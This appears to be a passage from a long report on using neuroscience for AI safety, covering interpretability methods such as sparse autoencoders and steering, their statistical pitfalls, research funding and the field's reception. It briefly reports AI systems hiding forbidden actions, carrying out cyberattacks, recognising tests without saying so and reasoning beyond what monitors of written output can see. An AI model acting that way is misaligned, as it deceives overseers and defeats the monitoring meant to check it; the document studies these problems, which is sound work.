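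Some interpretability methods clearly come from neuroscience. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), researchers developed representational similarity analysis, which compares how two systems group the same stimuli, for human brain recordings in 2008 and only later applied it to artificial networks. The same review describes linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, as essentially equivalent to an older method for brain scans. Ablation, which means switching off parts of a model, is a weaker example of borrowing because an engineer would probably try it without neuroscience.

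The curve detectors in an image classifier show how far the older methods can go. Researchers generated images that strongly excited certain units, collected natural photos that did the same, and guessed that the units detected curves. They then showed the units curves of different angles and tightness and plotted tuning curves, much as a neuroscientist would. Finally, they set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it reproduced the main findings. This last step, which nobody can do in a brain, is much better evidence of understanding than a label on a unit.

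But many units respond to several apparently unrelated things. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of the units in language models have a single meaning, depending on the model and the criterion. Neuroscientists had met the same problem and turned to populations of neurons, and AI researchers followed. In representation engineering, for example, a researcher can record a model's activity on honest and dishonest statements and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction d. Steering then replaces the activity z with

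z + c × d

where c sets how strong the push is. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a version of Claude that kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. Developers could use the same technique to suppress flattery or dangerous instructions.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why neurons in the visual area V1 respond to short edges at particular places and angles. As *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) explains, they proposed that the brain represents the world with as few spikes as possible. They treated an image x as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, each with a strength aᵢ. In a common version of their method, a program looks for the patterns and strengths that minimise

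E = ‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, so it penalizes inaccuracy. The second term adds up the strengths, so it penalizes using many patterns, and λ sets its weight. The program finds the best strengths for each image, adjusts the patterns slightly, and repeats. With natural photos, the patterns come to resemble the edges that V1 neurons respond to most strongly.

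*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) traces a popular AI method back to this work. The method assumes superposition, meaning that a layer of a model represents more features than it has units. This is possible if only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It takes the layer's activity z and calculates

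f = ReLU(Wₑz + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d f + b_d

Here f is a long list of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of W_d are the directions that represent each feature, like Olshausen and Field's patterns, and ẑ is the reconstructed activity. Training adjusts both sets of weights W and the offsets b to minimise

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

which has the same two terms as before. The main difference is that sparse coding searches for the best strengths for every image, while the autoencoder learns to calculate them in one step. This makes it practical to analyse a very large amount of model activity.

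Suppose a layer has two units but represents three features, with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If the activity is (2, 0), it could be 2A or 3A + B + C. Both reconstruct the activity exactly, so the first term is the same for both. The second term is 2λ for 2A and 5λ for 3A + B + C, so the autoencoder should use A alone.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths and miss weak features. If A's true strength is 2, the loss is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the autoencoder outputs 1.8, and it would output zero for any feature weaker than 0.2. Some newer versions therefore drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Versions with the penalty also have to limit the length of each direction. Otherwise, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction,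 which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, usually with a language model's help, and can test the name by steering. The names are often convincing, but the features may not be the model's own parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different individual features, even when each set as a whole covers the same region of the model's activity.

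### What changes with full access

AI researchers have advantages that no neuroscientist has. They can read every weight and every unit's activity, show the model any input, and get the same response each time. They can also copy the model's activity while it processes one sentence into its processing of another, and see how the answer changes. Recordings from a mammal's brain are partial and noisy, and even the best methods of stimulating it are crude by comparison.

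Many neuroscience methods are unnecessary for studying AI. To find out what a sensory neuron responds to, for instance, a neuroscientist may show an animal thousands of random patterns and average the ones that came just before a spike. A researcher studying an artificial neural network can directly calculate how each pixel affects a unit.

Mineault and colleagues concede that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights, and that AI researchers' tools are developing independently of it. They still want to borrow three things from neuroscience.

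Dynamical systems analysis treats a network's activity as a point moving through a space, and looks for states that the activity settles into or moves away from. It works best on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Transformers don't have a natural equivalent, so the roadmap suggests starting with newer recurrent designs. A language model does take each word it generates as input for the next, so it might be possible to study a long piece of reasoning this way too, although the method fits that case less well.

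Connectomics methods look for structure in the connections between neurons. In flies, they have helped explain a ring of neurons that tracks direction. They seem less promising for transformers, where most units in one layer connect to every unit in the next, so knowing which units are connected reveals little without the weights.

The third idea is to build networks that are easier to understand from the start by making them modular or sparse, or by giving each unit a position in space. A designer could, for example, add a penalty for long connections so that units with related functions end up close together. This approach would probably help safety the most, but a company is unlikely to use such a design if it makes the model noticeably worse.

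Mineault and colleagues also see promise in the opposite direction, where neuroscientists would use AI researchers' tools on sensory digital twins.

### Testing the methods on a known system

Neuroscientists can't check their explanation of a neural circuit against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on something engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

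"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017) first removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Each transistor carries out a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that many programs use.

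The other methods did little better. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring which parts of the chip influence each other got some links right but missed a real one in Pitfall. A search for common patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock and its memory read-write signal, which are real parts of the design but not enough to work out how the chip computes.

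Jonas and Kording had complete, noise-free data, so collecting more would not have helped. This is a problem for the roadmap's emphasis on large recordings. However, Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of booting a whole game.

AI researchers can often test what a component of a model does by changing its activity. For example, given "Anna and Ben sat down, and Ben passed the salt to", a language model should continue with "Anna". A researcher can change one name so that the answer changes, copy the activity of one component from the original sentence into the altered one, and see whether the answer changes back. Researchers used such experiments to identify a circuit that handles these sentences in a small language model, but this is still far from explaining why a model deceives someone.

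Later work follows the microprocessor study but uses artificial networks as the known system. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) describes training networks on the tasks that neuroscientists give to animals, then using those networks to check whether experimental tools give meaningful results. A trained network's weights and activity are fully visible, but it is not as good a test as a chip because nobody has a textbook explanation of how it works.

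Statistical mistakes are another danger. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photos of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions with a standard analysis. A scan contains many small volumes of tissue, and if a researcher tests 50,000 of them at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, about 50 will pass by chance even when there is no real activity.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI interpretability has the same problem. Several of its main methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. One likely reason is that the input has structure of its own. A random network will respond similarly each time the word "bridge" appears in its input, so an autoencoder can find a bridge feature in it. Méloux and colleagues want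 researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. At the very least, anyone who finds a feature for deception should check that the same method doesn't find one in an untrained copy of the model.

### Frameworks based on neuroscience

Since 2024, several groups have proposed borrowing neuroscience's standards of evidence as well as its tools. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) points out that critics of interpretability raise objections cognitive neuroscientists have already had to deal with. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues organise interpretability methods by Marr's three levels and use deception as their main example.

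At the computational level, a researcher would define deception for an AI system and find out when the model deceives and what it gains. At the algorithmic level, they would study how the model represents the truth and combines it with an intention to mislead. At the implementation level, they would look for the units and connections responsible. Zhonghao He and colleagues think most interpretability research has concentrated on the implementation level and neglected the computational level. This seems right, and it matters because a search for a deception circuit will go wrong if the test examples also include honest mistakes.

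Hu and colleagues give more specific advice about what each kind of evidence can establish. A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, scientists can decode the category of an object a person sees from activity in many visual areas of the brain, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise the object. A probe might therefore detect that a model represents a statement as false even though this representation does not affect whether the model makes the statement.

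Ablation shows that a part matters, but it can mislead researchers about what the part does. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song degrades, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's signals. A related problem arises in language models, where later parts can partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier one.

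Combining several interventions can show whether one part of a system backs up another. When mice plan a movement, both halves of the brain hold preparatory activity. After researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but after they silenced both, it did not recover in time. Each half could apparently restore the other. A model could have a similar backup for an unwanted behaviour, so if a developer removed one circuit and the behaviour stopped in a few tests, that would be weak evidence that it was gone for good.

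Other proposals compare models with brains directly. Fridriksson (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, uses records of which brain injuries cause which language problems as an outside standard for judging how damage affects a language model. Two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, and Fridriksson leaves open whether the similarity between patients' and models' errors comes from shared computations.

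*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) looks for synergy, which is information that parts of a system provide only in combination. For example, if two units each encode the result of a different coin toss, you need both to know whether the coins match. In people, synergy is higher in brain regions further from the senses. Language models develop a comparable synergistic core during training, and ablation showed that it is important for their performance. Measuring synergy could help researchers choose which parts of a model to study, but it doesn't show what the core does.

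None of these frameworks has yet shown that people who follow it find more real problems in AI models than people who don't.

### From explaining mechanisms to translating activity

Explaining a whole model by its parts, the field's largest ambition, has become a lower priority. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

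Lindsey also gives two practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning will miss more. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behavior.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do the translation. It has the same overall shape as a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in the middle instead of a list of features:

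activity z → description → reconstructed activity ẑ

One copy of the model writes a description of the original activity, z, and another copy tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. Training rewards both copies for making the error ‖z − ẑ‖² small, where ẑ is the reconstruction. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. The team confirmed its case studies with other methods.

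The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A description with one invented detail might still give a good reconstruction, and the two copies could in principle develop a code that misleads human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested the method on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents that used the descriptions were better at finding what was wrong with the model than agents that didn't. As with the microprocessor, researchers already knew the correct answer, and this sort of test is more relevant to safety than judging whether an explanation sounds sensible. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

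Neuroscience has followed a similar path. Researchers can recover words from a brain scan much better than they can explain how the cortex understood them. The analogy between the two fields still holds, but it now supports the more modest goal of reading a system's state without explaining how the system works. Neuroscience also still supplies ideas. For example, Anthropic has reported that Claude has a "global workspace", a term from a theory of how the brain shares information among its specialised parts, which holds thoughts absent from Claude's output.

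The change makes some of the roadmap's other proposals look less promising. If researchers can't completely explain an artificial network, even with full access, no noise and exact interventions, they are unlikely to completely explain a brain or its digital twin soon. This is less of a problem for plans that require understanding only one mechanism, such as whatever makes vision robust, than for plans to find and remove the dangerous parts of an emulated mind.

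Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons too early. In a preliminary study at the start-up Goodfire, about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B appeared to have one main function when positive and negative activity were counted separately. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata also reports that ordinary improvements to an old image classifier's design increased the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer from almost none to nearly all. This result is encouraging for the roadmap's idea of transparent networks because nobody made the improvements to increase transparency.

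The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that the head of OpenAI was particularly interested in this work. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how a researcher defines a single job. Neuroscience also gives a reason for caution, because neuroscientists found cells that respond to faces decades ago but needed many more years of experiments to learn how those cells contribute to recognising one. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. Researchers label a neuron using the text they happened to show the model, so the label may be least reliable in those situations.

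## Who pays for this research, and how much

Anyone with an open AI model and some rented computing power can test an interpretability method. Most of the roadmap's other proposals need microscopes, surgery or scanners, so they depend much more on funders.

A small share of the funding for this research comes from AI safety grants. More goes to neuroscience projects whose backers list AI safety as one of several aims. Ordinary neuroscience funding, mostly from governments, is much larger than either and pays for many of the recordings and brain maps that the safety proposals rely on.

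### Grants made for AI safety

Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* is the clearest example of funding for this research. Foresight awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total, typically in grants of $10,000 to a little over $300,000. It prefers quick, practical approaches to expensive long-term research. Foresight lists five grantees for the programme, including Isaak Freeman of the Boyden Lab and Maximilian Schons of Eon Systems. If each received $300,000, the total would be $1.5 million.

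Some of this money pays for research that is a long way from AI safety. Earlier grants supported a protocol for mapping brains with light microscopes and a simulation of how a brain develops from a single cell. Another project that Foresight Institute describes aims to measure and control every neuron in the worm *C. elegans*, on the grounds that understanding how neurons compute will help people build more predictable AI. That might be true eventually, but a funder who wanted more predictable AI within a few years would probably fund other work first.

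Foresight also seems to be moving away from the idea. It has announced a change of focus for the grant and is limiting its third-quarter round to a small number of exceptional projects. A later Foresight call, *AI-first science*, lists neurotechnology, biology and nanotechnology as sciences that AI could speed up. According to the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs, the wider programme gives about $3 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to $100,000, and the larger grants generally go to AI safety and secure infrastructure.

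The big AI safety funders have given much less visible support. The largest, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), recommended $1.1 million over two years for Convergent Research in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Convergent Research — General Support*. Convergent is the parent of E11 Bio, the non-profit that labels neurons with barcodes. But the grant was for Convergent's general work and came from a fund for abundance and economic growth, so it doesn't show that Coefficient Giving thinks brain maps will make AI safer.

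The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, gave the PIBBSS Fellowship $305,000 in its December 2021 round. The fellowship is a summer programme of 10 to 12 weeks for interdisciplinary alignment research. A neuroscientist might start working on safety through a programme like this, but it isn't a brain-data project.

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million. By the time the institute announced the first 60 grants, the total had reached £27 million, with backing from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and others. The project funds alignment research in general, and it is unclear whether any of the money has gone to work with brain data. The same is true of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large source of safety grants.

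These grants give no sign that a major safety funder has adopted NeuroAI as a programme. This is only weak evidence against the proposals, since the roadmap dates from November 2024 and funders tend to stay with fields they know. It does mean that most of the funding so far has come from people who do not spend their time comparing NeuroAI with other ways to make AI safe.

### Amaranth and its grantees

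James Fickel, an early investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, funds the Amaranth Foundation. In *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*, the foundation says it has donated or committed over $50 million in the past few years to NeuroAI, brain ageing, the genetics of centenarians and new neurotechnology, but it doesn't give a breakdown by project there. Its stated mission concerns longevity and neuroscience, and it mentions AI safety mainly in the profile of Patrick Mineault, who leads its NeuroAI research.

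Amaranth's three main neuroscience projects are the Enigma Project, E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech, which develops ultrasound devices for the brain. All three match recommendations in the roadmap that Amaranth's staff led. Mineault and colleagues recommend large models of neural activity, which Enigma builds; reconstruction of brain circuits, which E11 Bio's methods would make cheaper; and functional ultrasound. Adam Marblestone, a co-author, runs Convergent Research and sits on Amaranth's advisory board.

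A safety funder should treat Amaranth's roadmap and grants as one opinion, because the same small group produced both. This is true even though Amaranth may have funded these projects because its staff had already concluded they were the best, and even though the roadmap also recommends plenty of work that Amaranth's grantees don't do.

Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation as supporters of E11 Bio alongside Fickel, but gives no amounts. Of the four goals it lists, the first three are cheaper brain maps, molecular detail and therapies, and the last mentions AI safety.

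The Enigma Project launched in partnership with IMEC, a Belgian chip research centre, according to a copy of Amaranth's news on Granted AI. Some people who worked on the project have since helped found Metamorphic, a company that is training large models on neural data to develop "new approaches to intelligence". This aim is to advance AI capabilities, and it shows how easily a method first funded by philanthropy can move into commercial AI.

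Steven Byrnes has done much of the work on brain-like AGI as a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a non-profit founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Basis, another non-profit, contributed the roadmap's plan for cognitive architectures, which should be among the cheaper parts to fund because it doesn't require brain maps or implants.

### How a focused research organization works

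Marblestone co-wrote the first blueprint for focused research organizations in 2020, according to FAS, a science policy group in Washington. Convergent Research has helped set them up since 2021. It matches scientists with donors but doesn't pay for the organizations itself. It has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 people and institutions, a total that covers all fields of science.

Convergent Research's *Get involved* describes the process:

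1. Scientists identify a tool or dataset whose absence is holding back a field. A workshop and white paper to develop such ideas cost about $60,000.
2. Convergent asks outside experts about the most promising proposals and checks whether any donor is interested.
3. The founders write a detailed plan with technical milestones, and a plan for getting the results to users.
4. An anchor donor commits $10 million or more. Others can add $1 million or more, and can make their money conditional on progress.
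5. The organization hires a full-time team, builds the tool, distributes it and closes after about five years.

A typical budget is probably a few times the anchor donor's minimum. FAS cites a *Forbes* report that Convergent received $50 million in commitments to launch two organizations, an average of $25 million each, or $5 million a year over five years. Marblestone and Payne's plan to map five small mammals' brains, which IFP published as a request to Congress, would cost six times as much.

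The roadmap favors this form because it describes a lack of data and tools as the main obstacle. A university laboratory relies on students and junior researchers who need to publish, so it can't easily put dozens of engineers on one microscope for five years. A start-up could hire the engineers but couldn't easily make money from a brain map that anyone can download. National laboratories can run large projects but are slow to start them.

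These are good reasons to use a focused research organization for a connectome, but they are less relevant to AI safety itself. Convergent wants organizations that build tools for other people, so its list of common mistakes in proposals includes trying to "directly work on the biggest intellectual/commercial challenge in the field". In NeuroAI safety, that challenge is turning brain data into a safer AI system. A donor who pays for a focused research organization gets the data but depends on others to do that work.

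The fixed term also has a drawback, because a team that has worked on a microscope for two years can't easily switch if AI developers turn out to need something else. Convergent considers the risk that a project will do harm, and has turned down three or four potential organizations partly for that reason.

Governments have also begun to use focused research organizations. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Convergent Research have launched two in the UK, according to a press release in the Manchester Times, *Convergent Research and ARIA Launch Two New UK Focused Research Organizations*. One of them, Meridial, is building a microscope platform to follow synapses in living animals over time. This could show how connections change with learning, which a map of a dead brain leaves out. Meridial's stated mission covers development, disease, learning and treatment.

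### The BRAIN Initiative's budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of the neuroscience that safety researchers hope to use, partly through its BRAIN Initiative. The initiative's money comes from the NIH's regular budget, known as base funding, and from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set its yearly payments in advance.

| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act | Total |
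|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

The figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. In 2023, when the Cures Act payment tripled, Congress cut the program's base funding by about half. The payment then fell as scheduled, but the base stayed at its reduced level, so the total dropped by more than half within two years.

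President Trump signed the 2026 budget on 3 February. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026), most of the BRAIN Initiative's 33% increase came from the Cures Act's schedule, and only $4 million was new base funding. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) puts the whole NIH base budget at $47.2 billion, so BRAIN's budget is less than 1% of that.

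A bigger budget may not mean more projects, because the NIH now pays for several years of some grants upfront. A four-year grant of $500,000 a year, paid all at once, takes $2 million from the first year's budget, so the NIH can start fewer others. This policy contributed to a 37% fall in the number of neuroscience grants in 2025.

The Cures Act payments end with fiscal year 2026. If base funding stays at $234 million, the BRAIN Initiative will lose 45% of its budget and have about a third of what it had in 2023. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that 150 organizations asked for $468 million, double that base. Congress hadn't settled the budget by early December. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, temporary government funding runs out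 on 11 December.

The NIH is still starting new work. On 31 August it announced a programme on brain circuits that offers teams of three to six investigators around $1 million a year. Teams had 38 days to apply, a deadline that one former grantee called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

These budgets matter a great deal for the safety proposals. BRAIN CONNECTS, one of the initiative's programmes, funds methods for mapping a whole mouse brain. In fiscal year 2024 it gave $5.6 million to a centre at the Allen Institute, according to NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS* entry, and $3.3 million to a centre at Harvard, according to NIH RePORTER. Together, the two centres received nearly twice Foresight's total annual funding for grants. Both grants run until August 2028. The NIH also gave $2.6 million that year to a project on mouse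 cortex led by Anton Arkhipov, a co-author of the roadmap, according to NIH RePORTER's *Bridging Function, Connectivity, and Transcriptomics of Mouse Cortical Neurons*.

Digital twins depend on similar funding. The backers of the mouse visual cortex model that transfers between animals include three NIH institutes, the National Science Foundation, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and European and German science funders (Stanford Medicine, 2025). If the NIH cuts back, a safety funder would have to replace a lot of money just to keep data coming at the current rate.

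### Private donors and investors

Private donors could fill some of the gap, but they have their own purposes. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are the main supporters of the Stanford Digital Brain Project, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai also funds it. Stanford declined to tell The Transmitter how much they are giving.

Investors are putting in more than any of these philanthropists are known to have given. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026), the start-up Flourish has raised $500 million from Jeff Bezos, Alphabet's venture arm and others, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Flourish studies real neurons to design AI that uses far less power. The $500 million is more than the BRAIN Initiative's budget for 2026. Most start-ups in the area are much smaller. Eon Systems, the company behind the simulated fly, raised $3.5 million in a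 first funding round led by the blockchain company Protocol Labs, according to Untapped Ventures, one of the investors.

| Programme | Amount | Funder | Stated purpose | Place of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight grants | $4.5–5.5 million a year, all areas | Foresight Institute | Safer AI through neurotechnology | Main aim |
| Five-mammal brain map | $150 million over five years, proposed | US Congress, if it agrees | AI alignment, medicine | Main aim, with others |
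| Amaranth Foundation | Over $50 million, all areas | James Fickel | Longevity and neuroscience | One aim |
| E11 Bio | Undisclosed | Schmidts, Fickel, two foundations | Cheaper maps of mammal brains | One aim |
| Enigma Project | Undisclosed by Amaranth | Amaranth and others | A model of the brain | Minor aim |
| BRAIN Initiative | $429 million in 2026 | US Congress | Neuroscience tools and treatments | Relied on by safety proposals |
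| Stanford Digital Brain Project | Undisclosed | Mark and Mary Stevens, Clara Wu Tsai | A model of the human brain | Relied on by safety proposals |
| Flourish | $500 million | Jeff Bezos and other investors | AI that uses less power | Not a stated purpose |

### What the funders' other aims do to the proposals

Most funders willing to pay $25 million for brain research care about disease or ageing. This favours projects that produce general tools, such as better microscopes, which can serve both medicine and AI safety. Besides alignment, for example, Marblestone and Payne's proposal offers Congress progress on autism, schizophrenia and depression, a design for energy-efficient chips, and American leadership in several industries.

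AI safety can benefit from research funded for other reasons. If a donor interested in Alzheimer's disease pays for a mouse connectome, alignment researchers can use it for free. But the research choices follow the donor's interests. Medical funders have good reasons to study diseased brains, and less reason to record how a healthy animal behaves when it could gain by harming another.

Interest in longevity may have particularly influenced work on brain emulation. Foresight has also funded cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, and people who hope to live on as digital copies have reason to want emulation whether or not it helps AI safety. This motive doesn't make the safety argument for emulation wrong, but it could explain why emulation gets so much attention in plans for safe AI even though human emulation looks likely to arrive too late.

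Experiments that only test the safety claims have no such natural supporters, because nobody needs them to treat a disease or sell a chip. They include fair comparisons between brain data and adversarial training, and tests of whether brain recordings add anything to cheaper data on behaviour. Many would fit a small funder's budget. The 500 hours of scanning that Mineault, Griffiths and Escola suggest would cost roughly as much as one large Foresight grant. A safety funder would probably learn more from a few such tests than from spending the same money on a connectome that the NIH already helps fund.

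## How AI safety researchers have responded

The major AI safety funders and most AI safety researchers have had little involvement with NeuroAI. Mineault and colleagues posted a summary of their roadmap on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the field discuss new work, and it seems to have drawn no comments. Detailed criticism from outside neuroscience is also hard to find, so readers have to piece together the objections from debates about similar work and from doubts that Mineault and colleagues raise themselves. They thank Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic, for reviewing an early draft, but this does not mean he endorsed it.

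### NeuroAI in surveys of the field

A yearly survey, probably the broadest public record of the field, sorts technical safety research into agendas and estimates how many people work on each. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) came out about a month after the roadmap and doesn't mention it. The compilers also left out Steven Byrnes's work on human social instincts at first, but added it, with an estimated staff of one, after Byrnes pointed out that the previous year's list had included it.

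Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is much larger, with about 800 links. It has no heading for digital twins, connectomes, brain emulation or training on brain data. The closest headings are "Brainlike-AGI Safety", which is mainly Byrnes's work and has an estimated one to five people, and "Human inductive biases", which has four. Researchers on the second agenda hope to find out how people learn trust, honesty and a willingness to accept correction, so that AI systems could learn them too. By comparison, the survey estimates that more than 500 people work on improving current models' behaviour through further training.

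These omissions are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the 2025 survey covered work from 30 November 2024 onwards and the roadmap's first version came out three days earlier. The survey's compilers also spent only about two hours on each entry, and they warn that omitting a paper is not strong evidence against its relevance. Still, if a few dozen safety researchers had taken up the roadmap's proposals, the survey would probably have a heading for their work.

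Neuroscientists appear in these surveys mostly for work that uses no brain recordings. One of the papers that Arb Research lists, *Lessons from a Chimp*, was led by Christopher Summerfield, a co-author of DeepMind's 2017 review of neuroscience and AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and colleagues warn that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily and relied too much on anecdotes, and that AI researchers could repeat these mistakes.

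Yoshua Bengio, who is prominent in both NeuroAI and AI safety, co-wrote the 2022 call for NeuroAI. He now works on "Scientist AI", a proposed system meant to be safer because it would model the world without acting in it as an agent. Most of the roadmap, by contrast, is about making agents safe.

Some earlier safety agendas based on the human mind have moved away from it or become less publicly active. Shard theory used people as a model for AGI, holding that a person's motives are made up of many separate influences. By 2024 it had become mainly a programme of machine-learning experiments. The company Conjecture planned to build AI that partly emulates human reasoning, hoping that a system with human-like rules of thumb would avoid extremes. Arb Research knew of no public technical safety work from Conjecture in 2025.

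The 2024 survey also covers a group around the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe that studies how networks learn. The survey's summary of how this work might help ends with the hope that "someone else uses this work to do something safety related". Many of the roadmap's larger projects also rely on someone else to apply their results to safety.

At least one talk aimed at people interested in AI safety has cited the roadmap. Its abstract, *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety* (2026), leaves open whether brain-inspired AI would make systems safer, as Mineault and colleagues suggest, or whether wider use of brain data would undermine safety by giving regulators more to regulate.

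### What Byrnes learned from a year of applying neuroscience

Byrnes is probably the safety researcher closest to the roadmap's subject, but has recently spent less time on neuroscience. By the start of 2025, Byrnes had published a theory of how human social instincts might work and expected diminishing returns from more work on the brain. Byrnes planned to spend the year applying the theory to making AGI safe. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes progress that year as much slower than in the earlier neuroscience work.

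Byrnes gives several reasons for the difference. Neuroscientists have already gathered much evidence about the brain, but nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI that doesn't exist yet. Questions about how the brain works also have answers, even if nobody has found them, whereas there may be no way to make such an AGI safe.

Byrnes already had a theory to apply and still found applying it much harder than developing it, which should worry anyone thinking of funding the roadmap's larger projects. One person's experience over a year is limited evidence, but hardly anyone else has tried.

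Byrnes thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from one learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is more powerful than language models, and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent it. *My AGI safety research* describes this as a threat. It does not discuss digital twins, emulation or training on brain data, but the threat suggests how they would compare.

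On that view, a digital twin of an adult visual cortex probably does little harm or good, because it predicts the cortex's responses without showing how the cortex learned to produce them. Training language models on brain data would improve a kind of AI that Byrnes expects to fall short of AGI. A map of a whole brain is the hardest to judge, because it might reveal both the drives and the learning algorithm.

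### Is neuroscience too slow?

Mineault and colleagues accept that neuroscience has been too slow to affect AI, but argue that better tools and more money could speed it up. Whether it would speed up enough depends on how much time is left to make AI safe.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his estimate.

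The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The roadmap's big projects don't fit Patel's dates. Seven years from the revised roadmap is 2032, and Stanford's five years of brain scanning will end in late 2031. If Congress paid for the five-mammal brain map in 2027, the first complete mouse connectome would be finished in about 2029 and the whole set in 2032. The table gives a rough judgement of what each proposal could deliver, based on results so far and the proponents' schedules.

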